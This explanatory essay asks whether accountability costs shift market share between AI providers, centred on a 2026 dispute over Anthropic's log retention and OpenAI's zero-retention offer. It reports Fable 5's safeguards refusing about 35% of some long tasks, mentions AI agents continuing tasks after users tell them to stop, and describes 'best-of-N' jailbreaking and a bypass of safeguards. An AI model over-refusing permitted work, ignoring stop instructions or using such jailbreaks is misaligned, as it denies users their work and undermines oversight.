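# Do the costs of accountability hand market share to less auditable AI providers?

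## How audit costs could shift customers between AI providers

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to AI models to consumers and businesses. When a model leaks data, gives harmful advice or helps someone commit fraud, people may want to find out what happened. They can only do so if the provider kept records, documented how it built and tested the system, and gives outsiders access. This takes money and staff time, and some customers dislike it. A provider that skips these steps could charge less, release models sooner or promise more privacy, and so win customers from one that follows them. Banks, drug makers and delivery companies have faced versions of the same problem.

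Auditability is how far an outsider with a right to know can establish what a provider did and why. Traceability is the part of auditability that depends on records linking an outcome to its cause, such as logs, version histories and documentation. The accountability overhead is everything a firm spends or gives up so that others can check its conduct: money, time, features it withholds and customers it deters. A careful firm bears the overhead that its rules or promises require, while a careless firm is a rival that does not. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same.

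### The public argument

In a March 2025 proposal for the White House's national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) argued that American states give China an advantage by passing their own AI laws, which create "regulatory arbitrage". It reasoned that these laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so American companies would carry the burden alone. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related state bills that year and asked for federal protection from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government.

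OpenAI argued in its reply to a British consultation on copyright that strict rules drive AI development elsewhere, with investment and talent going to jurisdictions that encourage it. Google's submission to the White House (2025) was milder. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow AI down and opposed disclosure duties that would expose trade secrets or let competitors copy products, but it did not predict that development would move. NetChoice (2025), a trade association of internet companies, told the White House that startups were already delaying AI plans because of regulatory uncertainty.

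The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives the fullest reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri calls the industry's position the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on several assumptions, including that oversight slows firms down enough to matter. Abiri disputes this assumption with examples of uneven quality. IBM reports that common standards for tracking the origin of data cut the time it needs to clear outside data by 58%, but it is describing its own programme. Financial firms that completed testing in a supervised British "sandbox" attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though firms good enough to complete it might have attracted more money anyway. The American drug regulator is a better example. Its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, so a demanding check can become much faster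 without disappearing. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do damage, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest.

Both sides are mostly arguing about which country will lead. Evidence about national speed or investment doesn't show whether careful firms lose customers to careless ones, because a whole industry can slow down without any customer changing provider.

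### What the overhead consists of

Some audit costs are fixed, so a provider pays the same amount however much it sells. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for using taxes to govern AI, gives the usual example that large firms can afford compliance teams, while small ones must hire consultants or build the skill from scratch. A fixed cost of $1 million a year would be 10% of sales for a provider that sells $10 million a year, but 0.1% for one that sells $1 billion. Fixed costs can therefore move customers from small careful firms to large firms that are also careful.

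Other costs grow with use. A provider that stores every prompt and answer and runs a second model over them to look for misuse pays a little extra for each token (the unit of text providers use to measure and price AI use, roughly a short word or part of one).

Required assessments can also delay a product's release. China's July 2023 rules require a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, and according to Abiri this delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. Abiri also says that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once there was standard documentation for it.

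Finally, some customers leave because of the auditing itself, which can involve storing their prompts. A law firm that is not allowed to let outsiders keep its clients' papers will look for a provider that offers zero data retention, a promise not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing them.

OpenAI writes that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, prices drop by a factor of 1.1 in about two weeks, so a careful firm whose overhead adds 10% to its price is roughly two weeks behind a careless one. But a model that sits unchanged through a six-month review enters a market where rivals sell the same capability for about a third of the earlier price. The rate is OpenAI's own and won't hold in every year or for every task, but unless it is badly off, a provider should worry more about how long an audit takes than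 about what it costs. Still, the careful firm stays two weeks behind for as long as the overhead lasts, and a buyer who spends millions will care about 10%.

### What has to be true for customers to move

For the overhead to hand market share to careless providers, four things must hold together:

1. The overhead is large compared with the ordinary differences in price and quality between providers.
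2. Buyers notice it, as a higher price, a missing feature, a later release or a record of what they typed.
3. The careless rival really avoids it.
4. No sanction or loss of trust cancels the rival's gain before the careful firm has taken serious damage.

If the four claims in this chain were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, all four would be true about 24% of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a provider that hides its conduct well both avoids the audit overhead and delays customers' loss of trust. The real odds are therefore likely somewhat higher than this calculation gives.

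The rival does not necessarily escape the overhead. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, although American politicians often describe Chinese developers as free of oversight. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Abiri quotes, calls the rules "quite heavy-handed". Chinese developers therefore bear an overhead too, though it differs in kind and purpose. A careless provider also can't avoid the paperwork if its customers are banks that insist on it.

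Buyers can easily see a price or a release date. The extra money pays for a provider whose conduct someone could later check, which buyers may not notice or may not want. How many customers audit costs drive away therefore depends a good deal on who is buying.

### Buyers who cannot see the difference

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can lose its good products when only the sellers know which ones are good. In his example, used-car owners know whether their car is sound or a "lemon" but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average quality. That price is too low for some owners of sound cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

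In a hypothetical AI market, a careful provider spends $10 to deliver a service and a careless one spends $8. A customer who could tell them apart would pay up to $12 for the careful service and $9 for the careless one. If the customer can't tell, and half of all providers are careful, the service is worth $10.50 to the customer on average. At that price, the careful provider makes 50 cents per sale and the careless one makes $2.50, so careful providers have an incentive to drop their precautions. Once fewer than a third are careful, the average value falls below $10 and the careful providers lose money on each sale. They then leave or become careless, and customers can no longer buy the careful service, even though they would pay $12 for it and it costs $10 to deliver.

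### Buyers who prefer the lax seller

Other buyers know the difference and choose the laxer option. Car testing in New York State provides unusually good data on them. The state requires emissions tests and licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to carry them out. It also fixes the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station cannot win customers by charging less, but it can win them by passing their cars. The fee is small compared with the repair work that a loyal customer brings in, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

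In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28,001,355 computer-based vehicle tests conducted at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They compared stations' pass rates by the number of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, holding constant the car's mileage, make, model and age, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since 93% of cars pass, that amounts to roughly one more pass for every 80 cars that would otherwise fail. They estimate that there were about 39,000 extra passes over the four years, and they consider this figure low because drivers will travel much further than two blocks for a better result.

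Several results suggest that stations close together pass more cars because they compete for customers, rather than for unrelated reasons such as mechanics picking up tricks from their neighbours. Some 442 stations test only their own fleets, such as police cars or a university's vans, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when there were rivals nearby. Nearly all of the effect was in cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass fraudulently because a mechanic can erase the stored fault codes and the test allows more of the gaps this leaves. The effect vanished for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around. Newly opened stations, which have the fewest regular customers and can't offer an introductory price, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

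There is also direct evidence that strictness loses customers, as a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to that station the next year. Leniency rose with competition even though New York enforced its rules. In 2010 its motor vehicle department carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one per station, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The study does not present this as definite proof that competition caused the leniency, because the number of rivals near a station is not random.

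A customer's preference for leniency should count for less in AI than in emissions testing, where the fixed fee left stations almost nothing else to compete on. AI providers compete on price and quality too. The extra passes were also fraud, whereas a promise not to store prompts can be legal and sensible, and a hospital may want it as much as a scammer does. The pattern most likely to carry over is that the customer gains while others are harmed, as when the driver got the pass and everyone else had to breathe the pollution.

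### Buyers who pay for proof

A third group will pay extra for a provider they can trust. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how much extra they must pay. A seller with a good reputation can cut quality and keep charging the old price until customers find out, so the premium must be large enough to make maintaining quality more profitable.

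Write p for the price of the careful service, c for its cost, c₀ for the cost of the lowest quality on the market, and r for the interest rate over one period. A provider that stays careful for good earns p − c in every period, a stream worth (1 + r)/r × (p − c) today. A provider that cheats once and then quits earns p − c₀. Staying careful is the better choice only if

p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

Competition from newcomers, who must sell at the lowest price until they have earned a reputation, keeps the price from rising further, so the premium is r(c − c₀). If buyers need n periods to discover cheating, the premium becomes ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)(c − c₀), which rises quickly with n.

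With the costs from the earlier example ($10 careful, $8 careless) and an interest rate of 20% a year, the careful provider must charge a premium of 40 cents if buyers find out within a year, 88 cents if they need two years and $1.46 if they need three. The customer values the careful service at $12 and can get the careless one, worth $9, for $8. The careful service is the better bargain at $10.88 but not at $11.46, when even a customer who can tell the providers apart and values the careful service more will buy the careless one. In this example, the speed of discovery matters more than the size of the overhead. Shapiro also shows that a higher minimum standard shrinks the premium, because it leaves less to gain by cheating. If the law forced careless providers to spend $9, the three-year premium would halve, which could help careful providers compete.

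Banks come close to this kind of buyer. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) quotes a consultant who certifies AI systems for financial firms and calls compliance an "unbreachable barrier to entry" because a system that could not explain its decisions would not get approval. In such a market, careless providers cannot reach customers. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) go further in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*, where they expect the EU's AI rules to become a competitive advantage through legal certainty and consumer trust. Their position paper relies on analogies with aviation and medicines, and showing that the advantage exists outside regulated trades would require data on AI customers.

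Customers who demand auditability may also get only the minimum they require. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor whose customer will buy only above some level of auditability. The vendor provides exactly that level, because anything more would cost money and make it easier for a regulator to catch and fine it. Once the customer has built the system into its work and can't easily switch, it gains little from watching the vendor closely, so it watches less. In the paper's numerical example, the probability of harm is 37% when switching is hard and there is no independent auditor, 27% when switching is easier, and zero when an independent auditor is added as well. The model has only one vendor, so it can't show which vendors would gain or lose customers, but it does suggest that a vendor can meet a buyer's requirements without being careful.

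### Breaking a rule, escaping it, and being opaque

People often use "unaccountable" for three different situations. The first is breaking a rule, as a garage does when it erases fault codes to pass a polluting car. The second is avoiding duties, as a lender does when it does a bank's business without being a bank, which may break no rule. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) treats this as rational adaptation, in which firms respond to growing duties by moving functions across organisational or national borders to where the duties are lighter. The third is opacity, where a provider obeys every rule that applies to it but publishes almost nothing, so outsiders couldn't tell even if its internal controls were excellent. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is opaque in a further way, because it doesn't see how people use the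 model and has no logs to show.

OpenAI's complaint about Chinese rivals treats two different problems as one. A state law might not cover a foreign developer at all, or it might cover a developer that ignores it because no one can enforce the penalties. These problems need different remedies. Sanctions work on firms that break the rules, but firms the rules don't cover will carry on until lawmakers extend them, however energetic the regulator is. Opaque firms are a third case, and they change only if buyers insist or new rules require disclosure.

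Whether the rules cover a firm also affects how long enforcement takes. The enforcement lag is the time from when a firm starts a practice to the first sanction that makes the firm change it. If the rules don't cover the firm, the lag lasts at least until someone writes a new rule.

### Four questions for each case

Audit overhead should be measured as a share of price or sales, or as a length of delay, because a cost in millions means little without the size of the firm that pays it.

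A provider's market share can differ widely depending on whether it is measured by paying customers, revenue or tokens processed. A low-priced provider may lead in tokens while trailing in revenue. The provider that gains share may also turn out to be a large, careful firm.

How long was the enforcement lag? Even a heavy fine may come too late for a competitor that has already closed.

In New York, 10.9% of car inspection stations with no rival nearby were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. A strict station under competitive pressure can stay open by passing cars it would otherwise have failed.

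## Anthropic's 30-day log rule and OpenAI's zero-retention offer

In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began storing what business customers typed into its most capable models, even when their contracts promised that it would store nothing. Its largest rival did not take on this accountability burden. Twelve weeks later Anthropic announced a different arrangement. The AI market has offered few better chances to see whether record-keeping drives buyers away, but the effect is hard to isolate because the model's price, its safety filters and a government order also gave customers reasons to stay away during those months.

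### The rule of 9 June

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company began on 9 June to keep every prompt and output from these models for 30 days, on every platform where it offered them. It then deleted the data unless a safety investigation or the law required otherwise. The rule first applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to everyone. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology.

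Consumers saw no difference, because Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. They could keep using older Claude models without stored logs, but had to turn on retention to use the new ones. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the research firm Forrester warned clients that the requirement overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated.

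Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if the company's systems had flagged potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations with tools that blocked copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they looked. The rule therefore made Anthropic's reviewers traceable as well as its customers. The first version of Anthropic's help page carried endorsements from the security chiefs of two customers, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe.

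### Why a provider wants stored logs

A provider that stores nothing can still filter each request as it arrives. Anthropic argues that a filter that checks one request at a time will miss some attacks, such as "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

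That example is weaker than it looks, since a running count of blocked requests per account might expose the attacker without any stored text. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a harder case to reporters (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest engineer, and the provider has no blocked requests to count.

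Stolen credentials raise the same problem. Each request a thief sends with a bank's access key looks ordinary, and only a comparison with the account's usual traffic reveals the theft. Both companies also worry about AI agents, which may continue a task after their user has told them to stop.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agree that single-request checks are no longer enough for the strongest models. In the summer of 2026 they disagreed about whether the provider had to hold the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why that period should be 30 days.

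### Refusals and a reversal

Anthropic shut off both models three days after the rule took effect. Masnick (2026) reported that the Trump administration had put export controls on them after someone found a way round their safeguards. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, about nine weeks before Anthropic announced a new policy on 1 September.

Some organisations refused the rule during that time. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs well-known tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have meant handing over its private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. An adviser to companies, speaking anonymously, told Forlini (2026) in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle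 over data privacy* that many firms had an "almost allergic reaction" and that the industry "totally rejected" the rule. "Totally" is too strong, since Anthropic's sales were rising fast.

Anthropic's own admission is better evidence. The company wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, had "found it difficult to use models with data retention". A seller has little reason to exaggerate that. Nobody has published how much business Anthropic lost, and the named refusals are too few for an estimate.

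In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The following week OpenAI, its main competitor, declined to adopt a similar rule. On 19 August, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) repeated OpenAI's promise of zero retention for eligible business customers and previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for misuse across many requests. The next day, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let companies keep the logs in their own clouds. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

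Customers' complaints probably set the direction of the change, and OpenAI's offer may have hurried the announcement. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers. According to Help Net Security, eight members of a security group for the largest American banks had spent months on it, so they must have started before 19 August. That timing doesn't fit well with OpenAI having forced the change.

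The new system was not ready on time, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with zero retention until it was. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default, including for the newer Fable 5.2, and described zero retention as a temporary option for customers' internal applications. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This change came nearly 24 weeks after the rule began, and no regulator had asked for it.

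### How the two replacements work

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the records go into the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and access log. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the records.

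Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data. A million tokens is roughly four megabytes of text, which costs about a hundredth of a cent a month to store at ordinary cloud prices, compared with the $10 Anthropic charged for a million input tokens on Fable 5. The customer's larger expense is employing people to handle the alerts.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing begins in a similar way. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls or, in an option still under development in August, on OpenAI's servers under keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI then receives the category and severity of anything they find, but not the text, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can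 share those records with OpenAI to appeal. The August announcement gave no price.

The two designs differ mainly in who can act on a warning. OpenAI can cut off an account based on a label, though it can't check the label against the conversation unless the customer cooperates. Anthropic's design leaves the response to the customer. That works when a thief or a rogue employee is abusing a bank's account, but much less well when the customer is dishonest, because the alert would go to the organisation doing the harm. Anthropic says its real-time filters and enforcement systems still apply to customers on the temporary zero-retention option, which partly closes that gap but brings back the limits of checking one request at a time.

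Neither company has said in its announcement whether its software can connect activity in two customers' separate storage. This matters because an attacker with stolen keys from several firms could split an attack among them. Anthropic also doesn't disclose the length of its rolling window, so outsiders can't work out how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape notice.

Nobody appears to have independently tested how much misuse either system catches. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis in a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, observed in late summer that neither company had published an outside audit of its design. It added that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", since the provider's software has to unlock the text to scan it. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work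 on privacy-preserving infrastructure, listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems of such systems in the abstract of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Buyers can therefore partly inspect the privacy of each design, but they have to take its ability to detect misuse on trust.

### When confidentiality is the customer's duty

The banks did not see Anthropic as the careful firm and OpenAI as the careless one, and their view had some merit.

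Banks, hospitals and law firms have accountability duties of their own, many of which restrict who may see documents such as privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports and information that could move a share price. If Anthropic keeps a copy, it becomes what the customer's lawyers call a trusted data vendor. The customer must then tell its own clients, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. A compliance officer who refused Fable 5 on these grounds was doing the job properly. The same firm can value both openness about retention and control over its own logs. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's openness in June, and in September the company welcomed a design that kept the logs in Stripe's own cloud account.

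A customer can also keep its own logs when the provider retains none. If a bank records its employees' prompts, its examiners can reconstruct what the bank did with the model, but not what the provider knew. Someone harmed by an attack that passed through Claude might want to learn whether Anthropic had warning signs, and under zero retention Anthropic would have no text to show.

This conflict arose in the copyright case that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. The logs were evidence for the newspaper, but keeping them exposed users in a way they hadn't agreed to. OpenAI said the order did not affect zero-retention customers, because it had never had their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers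 in a lawsuit against the AI provider.

OpenAI was a careful firm by the definitions used here. It had promised zero retention and took on the extra work of building checks that fit the promise. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in order to catch more misuse. The regulated buyers who objected were trying to obey rules of their own, unlike New York drivers shopping for an easy emissions test. The two cases are still similar in that much of the benefit of catching a cyberattack goes to its victims, who are not party to the contract, while the customer carries the risk that its stored prompts will leak. Customers also benefit from monitoring when a thief has stolen their keys, which may be why so many of them accepted it once they could hold the records themselves.

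### What happened to Anthropic's share

The best public data series on AI providers' business customers comes from Ramp, an American corporate card and bill payment company. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the monthly Ramp AI Index, which includes the share of American businesses on Ramp's platform that pay each AI provider for subscriptions or tokens.

Ramp's index probably misses AI that companies buy as part of something else, because it identifies AI purchases by the merchant's name and the details on the bill, according to *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (2025), a TechCrunch article. A firm that gets Claude through its Amazon cloud account, for example, may not count as an Anthropic customer. The sample has grown from around 30,000 companies in 2025 to more than 70,000, and it leans towards technology firms.

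| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| May | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | 3.8 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7% | 40.6% | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

The April figures are from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, and the May figures are from TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. The July and August figures are from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, and the October figures are from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The June and September figures are calculated by subtraction, using the monthly changes that Ramp reported in July and October.

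Anthropic gained more than ten points between April and October, the half-year in which it made its best models harder to buy, but most of that gain is probably an artefact of measurement. Both companies jumped by nearly seven points between April and May, although OpenAI had lost 2.9 points the month before and neither company gained much more than one point in any later month. TechCentral.ie published the May figures in the third quarter, by which time Ramp had probably revised its sample or its method. From May to October, Anthropic rose by about 3.8 points and OpenAI by about 1.6. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, which doubled between April and October, is a safer guide than the level because a revision that lifts both companies equally leaves the lead unchanged.

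September is the only month in which Anthropic's log rule appears to have reduced its market share. In the weeks after OpenAI reaffirmed zero retention, OpenAI's share rose by about 0.8 points and Anthropic's fell by 0.1. That drop could be rounding, though, and OpenAI was also cutting prices. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the average price customers paid OpenAI had fallen 38% since 1 August, to 48 cents per million tokens, compared with 90 cents at Anthropic. Kharazian attributed OpenAI's gain in tokens to price.

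A count of paying businesses is also a poor way to detect this kind of loss. A company that refused Fable 5 but kept using an older Claude model still counts as an Anthropic customer. Many companies also pay both providers. The two shares, 44.8% and 40.6%, add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI in October, so at least 28.6% paid for both. One of those firms could move most of its work from Claude to OpenAI's models without changing either percentage. And 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers, so a few large refusals could greatly reduce revenue while barely changing the count. OpenAI complained about the index for a related reason, telling Axios that its large corporate customers don't pay by credit card. Big banks, which objected most strongly to the June rule, probably don't either.

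### Price or retention?

Spending on the model itself is more informative. In July, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, *Financial Times*, August 2026) reported that Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11% of spending.

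In a post on the July data, Kharazian attributed this to price. Fable 5 cost about $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol, and Kharazian concluded that it had reached the upper limit of what businesses would pay. The post doesn't mention data retention. The claim that retention also held the model back comes chiefly from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, which wrote that "many businesses declined to use Fable 5" as a result of the rule but gave no count. Gizmodo's *Business are shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for cheaper models* gave price as the main reason and added that early users had found the model's safeguards so sensitive that it was close to unusable. Evaluators running one set of long tasks reported that it refused about 35% of them.

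Autumn sales data could have separated these explanations if Anthropic had changed only its retention rule. But the company described its September release as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, so a surge in sales would have had three possible causes. Sales did not surge, as spending on Anthropic's tokens rose 0.5% from September to October, while spending on OpenAI's rose 2.1%.

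Fable 5 earned about 75% as much as Sol from Ramp's customers in July. Given each model's share of its maker's sales, Anthropic received about 60% of the two companies' joint revenue from these businesses. If the retention rule was the only thing that kept Fable 5 from reaching 23% of Anthropic's sales, as Sol did at OpenAI, Anthropic would have sold about 15% more without the rule. Its share of the joint total would have been about 64% if the extra spending on Fable 5 had been new, about 69% if it had all come out of OpenAI's sales, and still 60% if customers had merely moved up from cheaper Claude models.

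Price must explain part of the gap, so the higher figures overstate the effect of the retention rule. On the other hand, the July figures come from businesses even more concentrated in technology than Ramp's usual sample, and a technology start-up is less likely than a bank to refuse a model over who holds its logs. Even if the rule lost Anthropic some customers, the company kept growing. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Willison (2026), drawing on Hammond's article, and the rule was in force for most of that time.

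## Market shares and disclosure among AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI are only two developers, and they argued over one kind of record. If accountability drives customers away more generally, developers that disclose little should hold more of the market than those that disclose a lot, or at least be gaining on them. Testing this requires measures of disclosure and market share for the same firms. Both measures exist, but they are hard to combine.

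### How the Transparency Index scores developers

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT have run the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023 to measure how much the developers of large AI models make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model itself, including its design, abilities and tests for dangerous behaviour. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as how many people use the model and whether the developer reports misuse.

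The researchers contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write a report on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled the report from public documents, with help from an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. The developers could then contest their scores, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average. One of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.

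Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave AI developers an average score of just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by two smaller companies that sell AI to businesses, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. The two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney tied for last place at 14. The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed most of the indicators and made several stricter, so the fall is not entirely due to companies disclosing less.

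These scores measure public disclosure, which is narrower than auditability, so they are a reasonable guide to which developers are opaque but a poor guide to which are careless. A regulator or a court may see documents that the public doesn't, and a firm could keep excellent logs and still score 14. Some indicators, such as water use or plans for future models, would do little to help someone find out why a model leaked a customer's data.

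It also gives some idea of what disclosure costs. Developers had four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request, and one that declined said its team was too busy. A few weeks of staff time is a trivial cost for companies of this size. The larger cost comes from what rivals and claimants might learn. Eight of the 13 developers disclosed nothing on the five indicators about the make-up of their training data, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the silence on data to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. IBM, however, even disclosed its budget for one small model, an estimated $10 million.

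### Sellers to businesses disclose more

The four developers that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, more than double the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. On the indicators about how developers built their models, the four scored about five times as high as the rest. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a model into its own product takes on the model's risks, so it asks about training data and safety tests, while a consumer choosing a chatbot could do little with the answers. Such companies resemble the buyers in Shapiro's model, who pay extra for a seller they can trust.

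Part of the gap could come from who wrote the reports. All four business sellers wrote their own, and developers that did so averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36, so this can't explain the whole gap. Amazon doesn't fit the pattern, since it sells to businesses but scores slightly below the average. One developer refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was wrong for a company that serves enterprises.

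### Scores beside shares

Business buyers may ask for disclosure, but they don't necessarily spend most of their money with the firms that disclose most. The fullest figures come from *2026* (2026), the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on companies' AI spending. It covers spending through APIs, which let one company's software send requests to another company's model.

Menlo invests in Anthropic, which its report ranks first. The report also uses data from OpenRouter, a platform it marks with the same asterisk as Anthropic. By Menlo's figures, Anthropic received 64% of the combined spending on Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's July spending data pointed to about 60%, so Menlo's stake has probably not distorted the picture much, at least between those two.

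| Developer | Transparency score, 2025 (of 100) | Share of companies' API spending, 2026 (Menlo) | Change in that share since 2025, in points | Share of Ramp businesses that pay it, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 55% | +15 | 44.8% |
| Google | 41 | 9% | −12 | – |
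| Amazon | 39 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 31% | +4 | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| Meta | 31 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| Alibaba | 26 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| Mistral | 18 | part of remaining 5% | – | – |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 14 | part of remaining 5% | – | 6.3% |
| Midjourney | 14 | – | – | – |

The scores for Meta and Mistral follow from the group averages that Wan and colleagues report. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

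The table does not seem to show that developers lose customers by disclosing more. The three developers that disclose most are in a group that together receives at most 5% of spending, which is everyone outside the big three. But that group also includes Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, which disclose very little, and the market leaders rank in the middle on disclosure. IBM's share is also hard to measure, because anyone can download its Granite models and run them without paying IBM.

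Among the leading developers, more disclosure goes with a larger market share, if anything. Anthropic discloses more than Google or OpenAI, holds the largest share of spending and gained the most. Google discloses more than OpenAI but lost 12 points. On Ramp, the three measured developers rank in the same order by disclosure as by share, but with only three firms, that would happen by chance one time in six.

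Changes in disclosure also give little support to the idea that less auditable providers gain market share. Between the 2024 and 2025 indexes, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. If secrecy won customers, OpenAI should have done best over the following year, but its share of API spending rose by 4 points while Anthropic's rose by 15.

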